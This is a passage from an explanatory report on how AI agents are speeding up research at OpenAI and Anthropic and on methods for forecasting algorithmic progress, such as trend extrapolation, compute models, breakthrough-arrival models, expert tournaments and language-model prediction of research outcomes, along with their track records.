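Spending also rose. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, 62% more than in September, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. In separate questions, OpenAI asked researchers how much of their team's compute and how much of its staff they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of compute and 40% of staff. These trades were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that compute is not the only thing limiting researchers, since they would give up a sizeable share of it to keep their agents.

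More activity doesn't necessarily mean faster science, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also notes. Work that an agent reports as finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to fix.

OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. Pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

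OpenAI's results so far look less dramatic than Anthropic's. Its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the capabilities index, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only about 1.2 times as fast as the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports for the frontier since late 2024.

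OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the loss of the company's pre-trained models on held-out text fell much faster in 2026 than before. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes this acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. METR, however, credited AI with most of the speed-up at Anthropic. Both explanations could be right, because Pachocki was describing only pre-training, where an idea may take years to produce results. Anthropic's index also covers post-training, where an automatic check can score an agent's experiment the same day.

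## Whether algorithmic progress can be forecast

If AI systems are already speeding up research, as METR found at Anthropic, it matters whether anyone can predict where that research will lead. The forecasting site Metaculus called forecasting algorithmic progress "a key, unsolved challenge" in a discussion thread with questions about 2019 and 2020. It posed questions narrow enough to settle, such as how few frames of Atari play a program would need by 2020 to match a basic DQN.

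People who ask whether algorithmic progress can be forecast may want to know how fast learning algorithms will improve, what the next important advance will be and what it will let systems do, or when it will arrive. A method that works for one of these questions can be useless for another.

### Extending a trend

The simplest method is to assume that a measured rate of improvement will continue, but nobody knows the rate. Anson Ho's 80% interval for software progress runs from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, and differences of that size compound quickly.

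| Saving in compute per year | Total saving after three years | Time to reach a 1,000-fold saving |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 | 10 years |
| 3-fold | 27 | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1,000 | 3 years |
| 50-fold | 125,000 | 1.8 years |

Suppose some ability needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's largest training run. With fixed training budgets, better software alone would deliver it in ten years at the low end of Ho's interval and in less than two at the high end. These times may be too short, because part of the measured saving may depend on growing budgets.

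Epoch AI built a forecast on this method in 2023. Its model projects spending and chip prices to find the largest training run anyone could afford each year, then multiplies that by algorithmic progress to get effective compute. It compares the result with an estimate of what transformative AI would need, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch started from the rate of algorithmic progress in image recognition, about 2.5-fold a year with an 80% interval of 1.8 to 6. It then adjusted that rate because other fields might progress faster or slower, and capped the total gain. Both the adjustment and the cap came from polls of its own staff. The median cap was around five orders of magnitude, which progress of tenfold a year would reach in five years.

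Over many simulated runs, Epoch AI's model produced a 57% probability of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Epoch AI warned that these figures were what a well-informed extrapolation would predict, not its researchers' overall views.

Extending a trend is safer if progress usually comes in small steps, and the history of other algorithms gives mixed evidence that it does. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) studied areas including chess, Go, factoring large numbers and scheduling. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, roughly half of it from better hardware. Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades. Overall, better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, and the improvements were mostly incremental and fairly smooth over periods of years. Grace warned that people tend to write about algorithms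 that are improving fast, and that easily measured qualities may improve faster than the ones people care about.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, found much less steady progress. They studied 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks, each family a set of algorithms that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list. About half the families had improved little or not at all, but 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, because somebody found a way to avoid a calculation that grew exponentially with the size of the problem. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, so a trend line for such a family would be based on one or two jumps.

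Algorithm families were also more likely to improve faster than hardware on larger problems, with 18% doing so for inputs of a thousand items and 43% for inputs of a billion. The transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM follows the same pattern, although Sherry and Thompson studied only algorithms with exact answers, which excludes machine learning.

The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Grace tracked the performance of working programs, including all their tuning. Sherry and Thompson counted only discoveries that changed how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, and those are jumps by definition. Language models seem to have both kinds of progress. Trend lines predict the many small gains well, such as those in the NanoGPT speedrun, but there have also been a few large changes like the transformer.

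The best-known trend in AI is the growth of METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes with 50% success, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It reflects compute and data as well as algorithms. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. For models from 2024 onwards, it doubled about every 3.5 months, or grew tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*. METR's original report had mentioned a possible speed-up, based on only six models.

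New training methods probably caused much of the break. Epoch AI found a speed-up on three of four capability measures. On those three, two separate straight lines fitted best overall, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. To predict the faster trend, a forecaster in early 2024 would have had to know that reasoning models were coming.

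The new trend held for a while. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that February 2026's Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend line at 50% reliability and on it or slightly below at 80%. Claude Mythos Preview came two months later and scored about 8 points higher on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, a gain that had previously taken roughly six months. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forecaster who had recently written about the future pace of development says he "completely failed to anticipate this".

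### Modelling researchers and compute

Software progress could slow down if the resources behind it grow more slowly. A forecaster can project those resources and calculate how much progress they would produce, instead of extending the past trend.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did this with compute as the only resource. They assume that the time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute *AC*, where *C* is training compute and *A* the level of software, and that software improves through experiments that use an amount of compute *E*:

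*Y* = *F*(*AC*), d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) · *E*^λ.

The second equation is Charles Jones's model of research, with experimental compute, *E*, in place of research effort. If *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of software settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of total compute, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the time horizon's.

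For example, going from a one-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes about 7.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that is a little over four years. If the growth rate of compute halved, each doubling would take 14 months, and the same increase would take more than eight and a half years.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. They forecast that AI agents will reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with the 2029 date given by the simple trend. At 80% reliability the delay is longer, at seven years, because agents reach that milestone later and more of the progress has to happen while spending grows slowly.

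They checked one part of the theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, where the recipe stays the same and compute varies. If the theory is right, the time horizon should rise with compute along a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope in both families. A shared slope fitted well, with an R² of 0.91, though the trend flattened somewhat at the top. They don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

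The most important assumption is that compute alone limits research. This means automated researchers can't speed up progress on a fixed number of chips, and Whitfill and colleagues say their model would stop being accurate if that began to happen. METR's Anthropic study is some evidence that it has begun, since progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute. But the study measured progress with an index of benchmark scores, and the public version doesn't show whether compute for experiments grew faster.

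The AI Futures model, from the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, includes human researchers as well as compute, and lets AI systems gradually take over the researchers' work. This last part matters because growth in both compute and the number of human researchers is expected to slow. Rough estimates from May 2025, which fed into an update of the group's forecasts, put software progress at 6.3-fold a year. In these estimates, training compute grows 4.5-fold a year until 2027, slowing to 1.55-fold a year by 2031, and growth in the effective number of researchers at leading companies slows from 50% a year to 10%.

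If research compute follows the same path as training compute, and compute and researchers count equally, the research model implies that software progress would slow to about 1.7-fold a year with only people doing the research. Faster progress would require AI systems to do some of the research. The forecast for the 2030s therefore depends mostly on how much research they will do, and there is very little history on which to base an estimate.

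### Breakthroughs as random arrivals

Neither trends nor input models are much help in predicting the next transformer. For rare events like this, a forecaster can assume that they arrive at random but at a steady average rate, as insurers do with earthquakes. If there were *k* breakthroughs in the past 14 years, the chance of at least one in the next three is

1 − e^(−3*k*/14).

Someone looking back from 2026 to 2012 might count two major advances, the transformer in 2017 and the training behind reasoning models in 2024. That gives a 35% chance of another by 2029. Counting only the transformer lowers the chance to 19%, while adding Chinchilla's correction to earlier scaling laws and reinforcement learning from human feedback brings the count to four and the chance to 58%. The formula takes the count as an input, and the count depends on a judgement about how big an advance has to be.

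Even if everyone agreed that there had been two events in 14 years, a forecast based on that count would be very uncertain. The standard 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from 0.24 to 7.2 events per 14 years, so the chance of another within three years could be anywhere from 5% to 79%.

The rate of breakthroughs may not be steady either. Research effort has grown greatly since 2012, and if that has doubled the rate, the forecast based on two events rises from 35% to 58%. If good ideas are getting harder to find, the forecast falls. People also recognise breakthroughs late. The paper that introduced the transformer was mainly about translation, and an equally important paper from 2025 might not yet be on anyone's list of breakthroughs.

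In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) estimates how much computation, rather than how many years, it will take to find learning algorithms as good as the brain's. Researchers have probably used between 10^26 and 10^30 operations so far, and he argues from the laws of thermodynamics that evolution can't have used more than 10^45. If the amount needed is equally likely to lie in each tenfold step between 10^30 and 10^45, and the amount used grows 1,000-fold by 2030, the chance of finding such algorithms by then is 3/15, or 20%. Starting from 10^26 gives 3/19, or 16%.

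Erdil halves his 20% estimate to allow for errors in the model, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He then argues that the true figure is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute. His estimate barely depends on the starting point, but it depends on treating all the compute used in AI so far as a search like evolution's. That assumption overstates how closely training a chatbot resembles such a search.

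Epoch AI's 2023 model used random arrivals more modestly. It lowered the probability that about 10^25 operations or fewer would be enough to train transformative AI, because training runs up to that size had not produced it. This is a sound use of the method because everyone can agree that the event has not happened.

These forecasts are hard to evaluate. If no breakthrough arrives by 2029, that result will be compatible with forecasts of 19%, 35% and 58%. Scoring the method would take dozens of similar forecasts, and the field doesn't produce breakthroughs that fast.

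### Asking experts

Experts can consider factors that no formula includes. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and 89 experts answered forecasting questions about long-term risks. They argued in teams, wrote down their reasons and could revise their forecasts until the end of October. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compares some of their answers with other forecasts and later data.

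Superforecasters estimated how much more efficient training image-recognition networks would be by 2024 and 2030 than it was for AlexNet. Their median answers imply that the compute needed halves every 1.6 years (about 19 months), slightly slower than the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown had measured for 2012 to 2019.

The superforecasters underestimated spending. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, while Epoch AI put the largest run of 2023 at about $61 million. Many had multiplied current costs by a modest factor. They also didn't raise the possibility that the most expensive run might have produced an unreleased model, although such runs counted.

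Their answers also depended on the wording. When asked for a probability, about 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070. When asked whether they agreed that AGI would arise by the end of 2072, about 38% said yes. For the experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. Two more years can't plausibly explain gaps that large. The superforecasters also put the chance that the world economy would grow more than 15% in a year at 3.75% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100. These forecasts are inconsistent, since anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100.

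The tournament's "experts" include people who study pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change, because too few AI specialists answered the relevant questions for a separate analysis. The results are therefore better evidence of how careful generalists think than of what AI researchers knew in 2022.

### Judging an idea before anyone tests it

A laboratory choosing its next experiment only needs to predict which of two ideas will work better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a language model could do this. They collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, with a description of each method and a record of which one won on more benchmarks. They used 6,000 older pairs for training and tested on 1,585 pairs that each included at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff. People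 checked the test pairs by hand.

The system searches for related papers, summarises them and predicts which of two ideas will win. A prediction counted only if the system gave the same answer when the two ideas swapped places. Without special training, GPT-4.1 got about 52% right, and other leading models did about as badly. After training on the older pairs, it got 77%. Training it to write out its reasoning first didn't help, as it got only 48% right, so the version that works gives its prediction without an explanation.

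To compare the system with people, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in language processing and gave each a set of pairs on a topic they knew. Five people judged each of 45 difficult pairs, spending about nine minutes on each. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance, while the system was right 64.4% of the time. Choosing the best person for each topic after seeing the results raised the human score to 60.0%.

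The most realistic test used 35 new prompting methods that nobody had published, about half of them invented by an AI system. Researchers in an earlier study had tried them out, spending an average of 103 hours on each. The forecasting system picked the winner in 21 of the 33 pairs that had one, or 63.6%.

These smaller tests are weak evidence. The 95% interval around the system's score runs from about 50% to 78% with 45 pairs, and from about 47% to 80% with 33. The large test set is much more convincing, but it consists of published ideas, and few papers report a new method that lost. Wen and colleagues also used a language model to suggest hundreds of superficial features that the system might rely on, such as how specialised an idea sounded. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% where it didn't, so the system relies partly on such features.

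Even modest accuracy could be useful. Suppose 10 of 100 ideas would work, and a system classified each idea correctly 64% of the time. It would recommend about 39 ideas, including 6 of the good ones. At 103 hours per idea, a laboratory would spend about 630 hours per success instead of 1,030, but it would miss nearly four good ideas. Whether that matters depends on how valuable those ideas were. If most progress comes from a few big changes, as in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the loss from wrongly rejecting one idea as important as the transformer would outweigh the time saved by screening.

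The system also learns from results at whatever scale the papers used. Few academic papers include large runs, so it would have trouble identifying an idea that performs worse than the alternatives in small runs but better in large ones.

A follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), reports that small specialised models can match or beat leading general ones at such comparisons. It covers only language processing, and its experiments don't yet measure how much the predictions would help researchers choose what to work on.

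### Cotra's halving time

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is an influential forecast that depends on an estimated rate of algorithmic progress. She used comparisons with biology to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, then estimated when somebody could afford that much, given cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms. Her median date was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in 2022.

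She assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the compute needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the biological comparison. She deliberately chose a slower rate than the one measured for image recognition, because she expected progress on a narrow task like labelling photographs to be easier than progress towards something as general and poorly defined as transformative AI. She noted that she had spent very little time on this part of the forecast.

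| Source of the rate | Time for the compute needed to halve | Saving over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Besiroglu, with Whitfill's correction | 6 years | 1.8-fold |
| Cotra, slow end | 3.5 years | 2.7-fold |
| Cotra, fast end | 2 years | 5.7-fold |
| Tournament superforecasters | 1.6 years | 8.7-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown | 16 months | 13-fold |
| Ho and Besiroglu | 8 months | 180-fold |
| Ho's best guess in 2026 | 3.6 months | 100,000-fold |

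Most later estimates suggest that Cotra's rate was much too slow, at least for language models. But her figure covers the period from 2025 to 2100, which has barely started, and nobody can measure progress towards transformative AI directly. Her reason for slowing the rate might still prove right, because fast gains on benchmarks don't necessarily mean equally fast gains in general ability. If Whitfill's correction were right as stated, even the slow end of her range would be too fast. The safest criticism is that her range was too narrow for a number that remains uncertain by orders of magnitude.

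A more accurate estimate of algorithmic progress would not necessarily have made Cotra's forecast date more accurate. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model, the median moved from 2050 to about 2090, even though they expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. They also expected slower growth in spending, which would double every 8.4 years instead of every 2.5. Over 25 years, spending would grow 8-fold at their rate and 1,000-fold at Cotra's. A forecast with several such inputs can get the date right because its errors cancel out by chance.

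### Forecasts of AI-driven acceleration

Several earlier forecasts were too low compared with METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15- to 1.3-fold for the year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. Six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had put its speed-up at 1.5-fold or more.

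Other people were closer. In July, Kwa estimated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, though this estimate concerned individuals and not the company's pace. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for missing the possibility of substantial acceleration and for relying too heavily on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme when it came out in 2025, may have predicted the acceleration slightly too late, since Mowshowitz puts it several months ahead of that timeline.

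Forecasters outside Anthropic lacked much of the data. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October that it hadn't released, according to The Indian Express. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, and that the underlying pace hadn't changed. Anthropic's public risk report in August didn't correct that impression, because it understated the acceleration, according to a METR finding reported by KSL.

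The low forecasts might still prove right, because METR's estimate is very uncertain. A forecast by Benjamin Todd will offer a clearer test. He extrapolates Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads, and projects that Claude will be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027 and could plausibly have automated nearly all of it by the end of that year.

### Pace, content and date

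Forecasts of pace have the best record, as long as they look only a year or two ahead and concern something AI systems can already do. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives a good example. Someone looking at speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have made a decent estimate for 2015, but could not have predicted from them that reading comprehension would start to improve rapidly after 2016. Even the pace is only roughly predictable, since the doubling time in METR's original trend was about twice as long as in the trend that followed.

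Forecasts of what future systems would be able to do have been the least accurate, often because people assumed that these systems would be better versions of the current ones. Erdil collects several cases. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne argued that computers would be good at tasks for which a programmer could write down rules in advance. Neural networks soon learned tasks for which nobody could write such rules. Later in the decade, economists described AI as "prediction machines", which fitted the image classifiers of the time, but systems then began to write text and draw pictures. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do left out question answering, programming, mathematics and image generation, the abilities that people cared about most by 2025.

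Erdil thinks the economist Daron Acemoglu repeated the mistake in 2024, when he predicted that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from an estimate that language models could affect 20% of work tasks, measured by wages, and assumed that automating them would pay off in 23% of cases. That leaves 4.6% of tasks, with savings of about 15% on each. Erdil considers the prediction reasonable for a technology that amounts to better language models, but he objects that it leaves out every task that AI will learn to do in those ten years. The forecast runs until 2034, so it is too early to score.

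Erdil recommends forecasting abilities that AI doesn't have yet by reasoning from the resources the task should require, such as data, compute and a way to check success, with the human brain as proof that it can be done. This would have avoided the errors he lists. But he chose examples in which extrapolation failed, and a fair comparison would also need a list of forecasts made by his method, including the failures. Wen and colleagues predict which of two described ideas will perform better. This is a more testable way to forecast the content of algorithmic progress, but it can only be used once somebody has thought of the ideas.

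Predicted dates are the hardest forecasts to score because most of them haven't arrived. In 2012, Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their fields had come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers that getting there would take another century or longer. In 1999, Ray Kurzweil had used the brain's estimated computing power and Moore's law to predict that human-level AI would arrive in 2029. Epoch AI's 2023 model also had a median of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 10% chance of arrival by 2025 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2084 or never. That range may be justified, but it is so wide that almost nothing that happens this century could prove it wrong.
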